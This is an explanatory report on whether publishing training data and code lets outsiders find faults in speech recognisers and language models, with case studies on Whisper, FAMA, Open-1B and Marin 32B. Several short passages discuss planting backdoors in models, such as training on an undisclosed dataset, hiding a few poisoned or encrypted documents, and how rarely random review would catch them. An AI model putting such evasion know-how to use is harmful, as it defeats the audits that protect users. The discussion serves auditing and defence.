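# Open training data and open code as a way to find faults in speech and language models

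## What developers publish and what an outsider can check

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, continues a piece of text or answers it. Developers build both in much the same way, by having a computer adjust millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program reproduces a very large set of examples reasonably well. Users see only the transcript or answer unless the developer publishes more. Many developers sell access and publish nothing, many others give away the weights, and a smaller group also publishes the training examples and the code.

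Supporters of publishing training data and code argue that it lets outsiders find faults that nobody could see, or at least explain, by using the finished model. Testing that argument requires some vocabulary, starting with the terms for how developers make these models.

### Collecting, filtering, training, scoring

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built Whisper, its widely used speech recogniser. The team began by collecting 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet.

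Many of the transcripts came from older speech recognisers, so the team then wrote rules to remove text with signs of machine output, such as a transcript entirely in capitals. Software also compared the language of the audio with the language of the transcript. If the two differed, the team dropped the pair, unless the transcript was in English, in which case they kept it as an example of translation into English. After training a first model, they sorted their sources by error rate and size, inspected the worst by hand, and found partial and misaligned transcripts. They also removed overlaps with one test set, a collection of TED talks, to avoid contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or close equivalents, in the training data.

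For training, software cut the audio into 30-second pieces and turned each piece into a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. The model used the chart and the transcript so far to predict the next bit of text, and the software slightly corrected the weights after each prediction. The team then ran the finished model on recordings from other datasets and counted the wrong words.

A language model goes through the same steps with text alone, except that training usually comes in several rounds, each with its own data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists a first round on general text, a round on selected material such as code and mathematics, and later rounds on instructions and on human or machine preferences between answers. A developer who publishes only the general text therefore leaves out the data that most shaped how the model answers people.

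### Levels of openness

An outside auditor is someone who examines a model or dataset but does not work for the organisation that made it. An auditor who can use a model only through an interface can run a black-box audit, which means sending inputs and studying outputs. The auditor can rerun benchmarks, compare error rates between groups of speakers, and check whether the provider has replaced the model without announcing it, but cannot examine anything that happens between input and output.

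*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested a set of live dictation systems on whispered speech. Four of them left out 26–32% of the words, while no other system left out more than 3%. Words can be lost in the recogniser or in an earlier step that detects whether anybody is speaking, and the researchers could not tell which was responsible in the hosted services. They ran one of the four, Qwen, on their own deployment, so they could loosen its speech-detection setting, and the missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. The researchers found the fault through the interface alone. To find the cause and a remedy, they needed control of the system but not its training data.

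When a model has open weights, anyone can download its learned numbers, but the training data and training code may still be secret. An auditor can run the model privately, study its internal activity, retrain it on new examples, and confirm that two people have tested the same file. However, the weights do not include a list of what the model was trained on. This was a problem for *Prosody-to-Text* (2026), which used Whisper to test how much text a model can recover from muffled speech. Its 3,000 test clips came from a YouTube collection published after Whisper, but the recordings might be older, so Whisper may have been trained on some of them. *Prosody-to-Text* therefore added 1,000 clips from a 2023 television series, which Whisper's earlier training could not have included. This workaround is sensible, but it limits testers to recent material.

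Open data means that the developer publishes the training data, or identifies it precisely enough that others can reassemble most of it. An auditor can then search it for test questions, read the transcripts or listen to the recordings. An open pipeline means that the developer publishes the code and settings for preparing data, training and scoring. An auditor can then read the rule that discarded a transcript, or the line of code that miscounts an error. With both, and enough computing power, an auditor can change one thing in the data, retrain a small model and see whether the fault goes away. A fully open model has open weights, open data and an open pipeline.

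The text examples below follow the classification that Zingg and colleagues made in October 2026.

| Level | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe | Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Open weights | OpenAI's Whisper | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
| Open weights and data | | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
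| Open weights and pipeline | | Spain's ALIA |
| Fully open | OWSM, FAMA, OLMoASR | Olmo (Allen Institute for AI), Marin (Stanford and a volunteer community), Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 |

They found no notable model with secret weights but public data or code. They also count a model as fully open if the developer has published a large share of itsData, so even models in the bottom row may have some unpublished data.

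### Whisper and the open speech models

OpenAI has published Whisper's weights, the code that runs the finished model, and the code that tidies transcripts before scoring, but not the training data or the training code. The European Open Source AI Index's *Whisper* entry, generated in April 2026, still records both omissions. OpenAI gives outsiders less access to its newer recognisers. *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) describes two models that customers reach through OpenAI's programming interface.

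Three projects have tried to build an open model like Whisper. Peng, Tian and colleagues introduced OWSM, the Open Whisper-style Speech Model, in *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023), and said they would publish the scripts for every step, the models and the training logs. Tian, Peng and colleagues presented a later version, which uses 25 public speech datasets, in *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models* (2024). *OWLS* (2025), a follow-up that reuses those datasets, calls them publicly accessible but notes that some licences restrict their use.

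In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) trained an English speech recogniser of the same name on one million hours of web audio, filtered from three million. They wanted to copy Whisper's recipe and vary only the data. OpenAI had not published Whisper's training and data-processing code, so they wrote their own to match it as closely as they could. Any difference between the two models could therefore come from the data or from the reconstruction, and nobody outside OpenAI can fully separate these causes.

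FAMA, an English and Italian speech recogniser from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, is nominally the most open model. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *FAMA*, released its weights, code and data under open-source terms. But only 48,259 of its 152,363 hours of training speech have transcripts from the original datasets. Whisper generated the transcripts for the rest. Some of these are new, and the others come from a collection that Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024) transcribed with Whisper in *MOSEL*. An auditor can read all of FAMA's training text, but can't trace the source of a strange habit in the machine-transcribed two thirds beyond Whisper, because Whisper's own training data is unpublished.

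### Two meanings of "publicly sourced"

Developers sometimes describe training data as publicly sourced, which can mean two different things. Volunteers may have donated the recordings. The best-known example is Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which people read sentences aloud for anyone to reuse, and which holds about 33,000 hours in 137 languages. Or the developer may have collected the material from the public web, usually without the speakers' knowledge. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1.1 million hours this way from YouTube videos under a Creative Commons licence. Only 3.7% of that data has subtitles that a person uploaded, and YouTube's software produced the subtitles for the rest.

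Publicly sourced data is open only if the developer also publishes it. Whisper's training set came from the public web, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders cannot inspect it.

It also matters whether a developer publishes the data itself or only a list of links to it. Chen and colleagues offer the audio files for download. Ngo and colleagues published the identifiers of their audio and transcript pairs, which is closer to a list of links. Lists are cheaper to host and legally safer, and Zingg and colleagues accept them as open data if they specify the sources and the mixture. Zingg and colleagues still call a list a weaker release because the material behind a link can change or vanish, as happened when a collection of books disappeared from the RedPajama text dataset. An attacker can also replace the material.

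Suppose an auditor suspects that one YouTube channel supplied subtitles in the wrong language. If the owner has deleted the channel, the auditor has nothing to check. If the owner has corrected the subtitles since training, the auditor sees clean text even though the model was trained on bad text, and wrongly clears the dataset. A copy of the files as they were at training time avoids both problems.

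### Word error rate and format mismatch

Most speech results come as a word error rate, or WER. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, give the usual definition. A program lines up the output with a reference transcript, finds the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other, and computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Lower is better. Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can pass 100%: in one of their tests Whisper got stuck repeating itself and reached about 2,160%.

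The formula treats a "word" as a string of characters, which causes more problems than the arithmetic does. For example, a recording may contain "The meeting starts at ten", and a recogniser may write "the meeting starts at 10."

| Treatment before scoring | Reference | Output | Wrong words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The meeting starts at ten | the meeting starts at 10. | 2 of 5 | 40% |
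| Remove capitals and punctuation | the meeting starts at ten | the meeting starts at 10 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Also match numerals | the meeting starts at 10 | the meeting starts at 10 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

When a speech recogniser gets every word right, its word error rate (WER) depends entirely on the normaliser, the code that removes differences such as capitals and punctuation before anyone counts errors. Radford and colleagues saw WER drop by up to 50 percent on several datasets once they applied their own normaliser. They also warned that it might favour Whisper, because they had developed it by looking at Whisper's output. De Oliveira and colleagues complain that researchers often do not say which normaliser they used. When de Oliveira's team left punctuation in, two older recognisers that never write punctuation lost about ten percentage points of word accuracy.

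A normaliser can hide real errors as well as remove false ones. Whisper's English normaliser converts British spellings into American ones, so a recogniser that writes "color" for a London newspaper scores the same as one that writes "colour".

All of these are cases of format mismatch, a difference in how the same content is written or encoded between training, use and scoring that causes errors or false scores. It happens in audio too. A digital recording stores a fixed number of measurements per second, its sampling rate, and can hold frequencies up to half that number. Whisper converts all audio to 16,000 measurements per second, so it never receives anything above 8,000 hertz. A file's declared rate sets only an upper limit on the frequencies it contains. Converting a telephone call to a higher rate makes the file larger but doesn't restore the missing frequencies. Compression can disguise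 this further because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the Opus format always unpacks to 48,000 measurements per second, however narrow the sound's frequency range.

In *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge*, Zhang, Saijo and colleagues (2025) measured the frequency content of the public recordings used in their competition to clean up noisy speech. About a quarter of LibriTTS, a collection of read English, lacked the high frequencies that its declared sampling rate implied, as did practically all of the English part of Common Voice. The researchers were outsiders to both datasets and needed the audio files to find this. A black-box audit of a model trained on the recordings might have detected dull or odd-sounding output, but probably not the reason for it. They re-estimated the rates for their own competition, which left the original files unchanged. Much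 of this is harmless for a speech recogniser that discards the upper frequencies anyway, but it does more damage to systems that generate or restore speech, because they learn to leave those frequencies out.

### The claim and four questions

The claim under test is that when a developer publishes training data and code, outsiders find faults that they could not have seen, or could not have explained, from the model's outputs alone. It is easy to collect anecdotes that seem to support this and don't quite. So each fault has to answer four questions:

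- Who found it: the developer, or an outside auditor?
- Which published item did they need: weights, data or pipeline?
- Could a black-box audit have found it?
- Did anyone fix it?

Whisper translated Welsh into English far worse than Radford and colleagues expected, given that it had supposedly trained on 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data, more than for French or Spanish. They inspected the data and found that most of it was English speech with English captions. The language detector had mislabelled the audio as Welsh, and the exception for English transcripts had then classified it as translation data. A black-box audit could have measured the poor translations, but it could not have traced them to mislabelled English. Their paper does not mention a correction.

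The cause of the fault was not visible in the outputs, but it was immediately clear when OpenAI's own staff inspected the training data, which OpenAI has never published. The Welsh case is good evidence for inspecting training data, but it does not show whether outsiders would have done so if given access.

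## Whether the open-source software argument holds for trained models

People who expect outsiders to find faults like Whisper's mislabelled Welsh usually base this on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and redistribute. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond argued that if enough independent people review a program, every bug will be easy for one of them to spot. This became known as the many-eyes principle. Zingg and colleagues cite Marin's developers among those who have applied it to language models.

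Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same comparison for Llama and pointed to the success of the Linux operating system. But Meta publishes Llama's weights without its training data. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) accept that outsiders can attack such a model and report its weaknesses, but argue that outsiders can do little more. If a model overuses the word "delve", for example, the cause may be a large amount of formal Nigerian English in the training set, but outsiders cannot check this without the data.

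Applied to training data and code, the argument has three premises:

- Many reviewers find more faults than a developer's own staff.
- Training data shows the cause of a fault when the outputs fit several causes.
- Developers who expect outsiders to look are more careful.

### Do more reviewers find more?

The argument that publishing code helps people find faults is disputed even for software. Zingg and colleagues point to an empirical comparison in which open and closed programs did not differ significantly in the number or severity of their security holes. They also cite Heartbleed, a security hole in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that went unreported for about two years even though anyone could read the code.

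Open models probably have fewer reviewers than the big open-source programs. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares several of each, and lists universities, companies, hobbyists and cloud providers as the supporters of Linux. For Olmo, it lists academic labs and open-science advocates. They may be very good reviewers, but there are not many of them, and few have a business that depends on correct training data.

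### What data and code add to outputs

The best published case for giving auditors more than an interface is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes access to a model's internals, such as its weights, from "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

They object to black-box audits mainly because a system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so an audit that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist. Auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a question, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, just as the whispered words in the dictation tests could have been lost in either of two places. And an auditor who finds a failure can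 suggest little more than training on the examples that failed, which may not fix the underlying problem.

According to Casper and colleagues, data and documentation help auditors trace a problem back to a dataset or a decision and choose better tests. For example, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers during training knows which social biases to test for.

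There is also a respectable case for the plain black-box audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. A flawed dataset may do no harm to the finished model, and only a test of the model can show whether it does. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. Casper and colleagues report that the company said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. That may be true of performance, but it does not help anyone who wants to know why a system fails.

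These positions can be reconciled, because black-box tests reveal a symptom and the data narrows down its causes. However, a suspicious pattern in the data is often only part of the explanation. Suppose the developers of the model that overuses "delve" published everything. An auditor could count the word in each part of the training data and might find it concentrated in one source. To confirm that this source was responsible, the auditor would have to train a model without it, or at least run a smaller version of that experiment. The Welsh case was unusually easy because it is clear without an experiment why mislabelled English teaches a model little Welsh.

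### Access without publication

Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors access, which does not require publication. They propose interfaces that let an auditor run analyses without copying the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person, as a precedent for the secure rooms.

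If a few trusted auditors can trace a mislabelled dataset under a confidentiality agreement, the premise about causes is not a reason to publish the dataset to everyone. The case for publication then depends on the number and variety of the reviewers. Auditors hired to look for dangerous behaviour may not include a Welsh speaker, and are unlikely to check whether the spelling in the transcripts matches the spelling in the test set. Publication also stops the developer from choosing who looks. This matters because developers have strong incentives to restrict auditors unless the law requires otherwise, as Casper and colleagues observed in early 2024. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had been given only black-box access, with at most some summary documentation.

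### Four differences from software

Zingg and colleagues argue that the software argument mostly fails for language models, and they give four differences between models and software. They are writing about security, and they ask whether users can trust a developer who might be lying and whether openness helps attackers more than defenders. Most of the faults in this report are accidents. A developer who mixes up two spelling standards is not hiding anything, so each difference has to be judged again for accidental faults.

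Anyone can compile published source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the developer's distributed program. To do the same for a model, an outsider would have to train it again, which is very expensive and normally produces slightly different weights. So outsiders cannot confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights.

Being unable to check that a model was trained on its published data is mainly a problem when the developer is dishonest. A developer who wanted to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers, could train on one dataset and publish another. An honest developer has no reason to do this, although a careless one might upload the wrong version. Reproducibility also matters to an auditor who retrains a model to test a suspected cause of a fault. Two runs can differ by chance, so the auditor may need several runs with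 the suspected cause and several without it to tell a small effect from chance.

Trained models are harder to patch than ordinary software. Programmers can usually close a security hole by changing a few lines and sending out an update. The quick ways of removing something from a language model, such as a little extra training, are unreliable and sometimes only make it harder to detect. Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch is certain to work, and nobody can force an update on people who have already downloaded the weights.

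Quick fixes can also fail for accidental faults, but this affects whether people can fix a fault, not whether they can find it. The problem is probably less severe for accidental faults, because the evidence that quick fixes fail comes largely from backdoors and dangerous knowledge, where an attacker is trying to bring the behaviour back, and nobody is trying to bring back a misspelling. Fixing a fault in the scoring code requires no retraining, only correcting the line and running the scores again.

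A security flaw in a program usually hurts whoever runs the program, which gives them a reason to install the fix. If a model can be prompted to explain how to make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model, and the person asking will want to keep the unfixed version. This is a serious argument against publishing the weights of dangerous models, but it has little to do with finding mistakes in training data. A speech recogniser can also hurt third parties, for example by getting a patient's dose wrong when a doctor dictates it, but the doctor does not want to keep the faulty version.

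Trained models are harder to interpret than source code. Programmers write code for other people to read, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Zingg and colleagues say that the training data of the leading models is too large to inspect in the necessary depth, by hand or with software. Even someone who finds an odd document in the data cannot be confident how it affected the model.

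For accidental faults, this is the most serious of the four, but it is much more true of weights than of data. Nobody can tell that a weight is wrong by looking at it. People can read or listen to training data, so anyone who speaks Welsh can hear that a clip labelled as Welsh is in English. The difficulty is how much data there is.

Accidental faults also tend to be easier to find than sabotage. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which a few poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and other work showing that an attacker can keep the harmful content encrypted until the trigger appears. A broken language detector, by contrast, repeats the same mistake thousands of times, and nobody is trying to hide it.

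### What the critics concede

Zingg and colleagues see some value in publishing code and data. They accept that the many-eyes principle applies to the pipeline, which is mostly ordinary code. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, that came with malicious code in the data-loading scripts. Reviewers can catch such code if they can read the scripts, and they can also see whether the scripts feed the data to the model in a manipulated order. Users can search the training data for benchmark questions only if it is open.

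Normalisers and scoring scripts are pipeline code, so the open-source software argument applies to them about as well as to any other software. A reviewer can read a line, run it on an example and propose a correction.

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) also treats each component separately. It argues that open training code lets others replicate and check a result, but that even complete code does not show how a model will behave, since that depends largely on the weights. It also warns that developers often use smaller models to filter or rank documents before training, and that many of those models are themselves closed. If such a filter removes transcripts in a regional spelling, the fault is their absence, and a reviewer of the published dataset has no faulty document to find.

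Zingg and colleagues describe a similar gap when another model has written some of the training data. The new model may reproduce the older model's tendencies, and the older model is often closed. FAMA has this gap because its training data includes transcripts generated by Whisper.

### How much reading is enough?

The objection that training data is too large to inspect can be made more precise. Suppose that a share *f* of the documents contain a certain fault, and that a reviewer reads *n* documents chosen at random. Each document misses the fault with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

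1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about three divided by *f*.

| Documents with the fault | Chance of seeing it in a sample of 100 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

The number of documents a reviewer must check to find a fault does not depend on the size of the dataset. If a fault occurs in one document in a hundred, the reviewer needs to check about 300 documents to find it, whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion.

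Reading even a small part of a training set takes a long time. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, published a training set of 332 million documents. These average 1,356 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is very roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes' reading. One person could read 300 documents in about 20 hours, but 30,000 would take 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. A fault in only one document in 10,000 would still affect about 33,000 documents in this dataset.

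Having many reviewers helps because they can divide the reading. A hundred volunteers who each read a different 300 documents could do a year of one person's full-time work in 20 hours each. They would have to draw their samples separately and keep a record of what they read, so that they don't all read the first page of the dataset viewer.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If they notice it only half the time, they need to read about twice as many documents. Some faults don't show up in any single document. A reviewer reading one page can't tell that the dataset contains forty copies of it, and a transcript in American spelling looks fine until someone compares it with a test set in British spelling.

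However, faults often cluster, and a reviewer who knows where to look can do far better than one who samples at random. Whisper's 9,000 hours of supposed Welsh translation made up about 1.3% of its training audio, and most of those hours were faulty. A reviewer drawing clips from the whole training set would have needed between 225 and 450 of them for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, while five clips from the Welsh translation data would have been enough. OpenAI's staff knew to look there because the model's Welsh scores were so bad. A black-box result like this can cut the listening from a few hours to a few minutes. Software can also search every document for a known pattern, but somebody has to think of the pattern first.

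Open training data and code don't help much against a careful saboteur. If an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of 332 million, reviewers would have to read about four million at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and they might not recognise it.

The same numbers bear on whether openness makes developers careful. Casper and colleagues argue that developers are less likely to take risks when they have to show auditors how they worked. Zingg and colleagues reply that scrutiny deters little if it rarely catches anyone. Anybody can rebuild a program and expose a false release, but almost nobody can do this for a model, and developers know it. Each argument seems right for a different kind of fault. A developer who publishes a dataset with a mistake in every hundredth document should expect the embarrassment of an outsider reporting it fairly soon, but one who plants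 250 documents probably need not worry about being caught. Neither group measures whether developers who publish their data make fewer mistakes, so the claim that openness makes them careful is plausible but untested.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Of the four differences, engineers have come closest to removing limited reproducibility. The problem begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, so they round after nearly every operation, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

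A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different sums for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 depending on the order in which it adds them. If it works from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, then adds the second 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 is 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

| Order | First result | Final result |
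|---|---|---|
| (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) | 0.008 | 1.01 |

Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. But training involves an enormous number of sums, and graphics processors split each long sum into thousands of parts and combine them in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Each correction to the weights also builds on the previous one, so tiny differences accumulate. Two people can follow the same recipe on the same data and end up with different models without either making a mistake.

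Many training programs have a "deterministic" setting that fixes the order on one machine. Donaghy and colleagues point out that this is not enough for an audit, because a different processor may still give a different answer. An outsider rarely has the developer's hardware.

The Marin project had already made some progress towards repeatable training. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, report that the training of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model stayed reproducible to the last bit through repeated interruptions and moves between different Google chips. The software can also retrieve any batch of training data exactly as the model received it, which helps anyone studying the effect of a particular batch. Kilaru works for Google, which makes the chips and the underlying software, and the post does not describe a way for outsiders to check the run on ordinary computers.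 But it does show that large training runs can be more repeatable than Zingg and colleagues suggest.

### Open-1B, a training run that outsiders can replay

Open-1B is a language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues built it so that outsiders could check every step of its training. Their company, Gensyn, released the training data, the training code, the weights from every hundredth step, and a program for auditing the run.

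Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes arithmetic give the same results on different processors. It adds numbers in the same order on every processor, even when a different order would be faster on a particular chip. It also removes several smaller differences between chips. For example, Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero while others keep them, so RepOps turns them into zero on every machine.

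The data must also come in a fixed order. In an ordinary training run, the order depends on how many processors share the work. The Open-1B team instead defined a single sequence for the whole run. Starting from one published number, a random-number generator chooses which source supplies the next document, and other generators shuffle the documents within each source. The software joins the documents and cuts them into pieces of equal length before handing the pieces out to the processors, so the sequence is the same with eight processors or forty-eight.

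At every step, the software also computed hashes of the data, the weights and the corrections. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file, however small, gives a different one. An auditor can then check a step as follows:

1. Load the published state of the model from before the step.
2. Reconstruct the data that each of the 48 processors received.
3. Do the work of all 48 processors on one machine, one after another, and add up their corrections in the original order.
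4. Apply the combined correction to the weights.
5. Compare the hashes of the result with the published ones.

If the hashes match, the step happened as the developers said, because any undisclosed data used in that step would have changed the hash. The auditor can use a laptop, although it will take much longer than the original cluster did.

The whole run is much harder to check because it had 80,957 steps and took 48 high-end processors almost four weeks. One of those processors would need more than three and a half years to repeat it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore apply the many-eyes principle and want many volunteers to check individual steps until they have covered them all. But a dishonest developer needs to cheat in only one step, and volunteers who chose steps at random would need about 243,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. If they coordinated and never repeated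 a step, they would still need to check 95% of the run. The team compared hashes whenever it restarted training and repeated some steps, but the paper does not report how many steps outsiders have checked.

Zingg and colleagues know of Open-1B and accept that the method works for models of about this size. But they say it is not yet efficient enough for the leading models and requires a lot of computing from whoever does the checking. They also discuss an alternative that needs less computing, in which a secure area of the processor signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. So far, researchers have shown this only for small models and for adjusting existing ones.

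### The price of a verifiable run

Reproducible arithmetic is slow. Training Open-1B with it took 29.5 days on six machines with eight processors each, and used about 5% of the processors' theoretical speed. An optimised version in PyTorch, the standard training software, reached about 27% on the same machines and processed text roughly five times as fast.

Even that comparison understates the slowdown, because it leaves out hashing, which took about six seconds per step, a fifth of the running time. With hashing on, as it was for the released model, the paper's figures imply that the run was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The team expects to remove most of the hashing time by moving that work onto the graphics processors.

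A slower run processes less text for the same money. Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an earlier open model of similar size, and Donaghy and colleagues attribute its weaker results to this. It averaged 25.4 on their benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, although it did better on a few, including a set of school science questions. A developer who wants the best model for a given budget would not train this way today.

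The paper calls RepOps "proprietary", and all nine of the paper's authors work for Gensyn, which owns the library and has a commercial interest in persuading people that training needs verification. This does not make the hashes wrong, and anyone can test them by running the audit program. But an auditor who can run the library without being free to inspect and rewrite it still has to trust Gensyn to do the arithmetic correctly.

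For accidental faults, the more important limit is that a replay only checks whether the developers followed their stated procedure, which may itself contain a mistake. In an earlier run of Open-1B, the team noticed that the corrections to the weights were slowly growing. Using training records and code that a black-box audit would not have reached, they found that their own code was setting one group of corrections to zero, and they fixed it before training the released model. A replay of the faulty steps would have reproduced the bug and matched the original run.

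Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit does not remove biases from the model but lets an auditor be certain which data the biases could have come from. They assembled the training set from four public collections and relied mostly on filtering already done by the collections' makers. They did not remove near-identical pages that appeared in both web collections, so the model was probably trained on some text more than once. An auditor can prove exactly which copies the model was trained on and at which step, but someone still has to notice that they are copies.

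## Case reports of format mismatches in data and scoring code

In most documented cases, somebody noticed a number that looked wrong and traced it back to the data or the code. People rarely find a fault by reading training data from the beginning. The cause was often a format mismatch. Some of the most detailed reports come from the Marin project, whose team writes a long account of what went wrong in each of its large training runs.

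### A leaked test that lowered the score

In 2025 Marin trained Marin 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on about 6.4 trillion tokens. Anyone could follow the code, data recipes and training curves during the run. The project had only one full-time research engineer that summer and a few doctoral students giving advice, according to *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a post by the Marin team on Google's open-source blog.

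The run ended with a cooldown, in which developers make smaller and smaller corrections to the weights and give the model a larger share of high-quality text. After the first cooldown, Marin 32B did well against OLMo 2 32B, the best fully open model of its size at the time, except on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It scored 54.7 there, about 22 points below the weakest of the models the team compared it with. The results looked much more reasonable when the team put the questions in a different prompt format. A model that can do the arithmetic should not depend so heavily on the format, so the team looked for a cause.

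The team found GSM8K's test questions in a file called test.json in its maths data, which came from Dolmino, a public collection made for the OLMo 2 models. The team had corrected its preprocessing code to skip this file, but the training run used an older copy of the dataset that was still on the computing cluster. Anyone who read only the corrected code would have concluded that the test questions were not in the training data.

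Contamination usually raises a score because the model has already seen the answers, but here it had seen them in a different format from the one used in the test. GSM8K's original worked solutions repeat each calculation inside tags, so "16-7=9" appears as "16-7=<<16-7=9>>9". The testing program that Marin used keeps these tags, but Dolmino's copy of the questions left them out, so the model had learned these questions with untagged solutions.

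Surprisal measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. It is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the text. Text with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and text with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Marin reports that contamination greatly increased the surprisal of the tags, and that the model did much worse on questions with the tags than on the same questions without them. The team tentatively attributes the poor answers to the increased surprisal.

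The team was somewhat lucky that Dolmino's layout differed from the test's. If the layouts had matched, the leaked questions would probably have raised the score, and people are less likely to investigate a good score than a bad one.

For the second attempt, the team went back to the weights from before the cooldown and replaced Dolmino's maths data with other sources. GSM8K rose to 69.1. It would be wrong to credit the whole gain of 14 points to removing the test questions, because the team changed several other things:

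- It replaced the method for shuffling the data.
- It raised the share of sources labelled as maths from about 5% of the mixture to about 15%.
- It added educational Python code partway through.

The model also improved on MATH, a harder maths benchmark, from 10.4 to 15.3, and the team had no reason to think those questions had leaked. More and better maths data could therefore explain much of the GSM8K gain. After the repair, the model was still seven points behind OLMo 2 on GSM8K. The Marin team accepts that the model's weak maths may have other causes.

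A third cooldown that removed only the leaked questions would have isolated their effect. But each cooldown used about a sixth of all the text in the run, so a team with one full-time engineer understandably did not do another.

A black-box audit could have found that the model was strangely sensitive to the prompt format, but tracing this to an old copy of a file required access to the exact data the model received. The team has since added checks to catch similar mistakes.

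### A shuffle that left neighbours together

The first cooldown had another fault. Near step 190,000, about 2,000 steps before the end, the training loss suddenly moved to a new level and stayed there. This loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss on separate test text did not change. The team normally saw this pattern when it changed the mixture of data, but it had not done so here.

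They already suspected the shuffle. Developers shuffle training data so that each batch, the group of examples behind one correction to the weights, is a fair sample of the whole. Storing a shuffled list of every example takes a lot of space, so Marin's software calculated the order with a formula:

*p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*

Here *N* is the number of items in the dataset, *x* is a place in the training order, and *p*(*x*) is the stored item that goes there. "Mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. If *a* and *N* have no common factor, every item appears exactly once, but the items may not be well mixed.

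If a dataset has 1,000,000 items, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, the training order is items 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on. The first batch of 8,192 items, the size Marin used for most of the run, ends at item 24,573, so it all comes from the first 2.5% of the data. The next batch comes from the next 2.5%. If the dataset groups pages by website, the model trains on one website after another. Some other values of *a* are no better.

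| *a* | Training order | Source of the first 8,192 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9 … | First 2.5% of the data |
| 999,997 | 0, 999,997, 999,994, 999,991 … | Last 2.5%, apart from item 0 |
| 500,001 | 0, 500,001, 2, 500,003 … | Two slices of 0.8%, at the start and in the middle |

Marin's software kept the proportions of the datasets steady because it drew from each one separately. This had protected earlier runs from a bad shuffle, but it did nothing about the order within a dataset.

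The team replaced the formula with a Feistel network, a method from cryptography for scrambling numbers reversibly. It works as follows:

1. Write the item's place as a binary number and split the digits into a left half *L* and a right half *R*.
2. Use *R* and a secret or random key *k* to calculate a scrambled number, *F*(*R*, *k*).
3. Flip each digit of *L* where *F* has a 1. The result is the new right half, and the old *R* becomes the new left half.
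4. Repeat with other keys.

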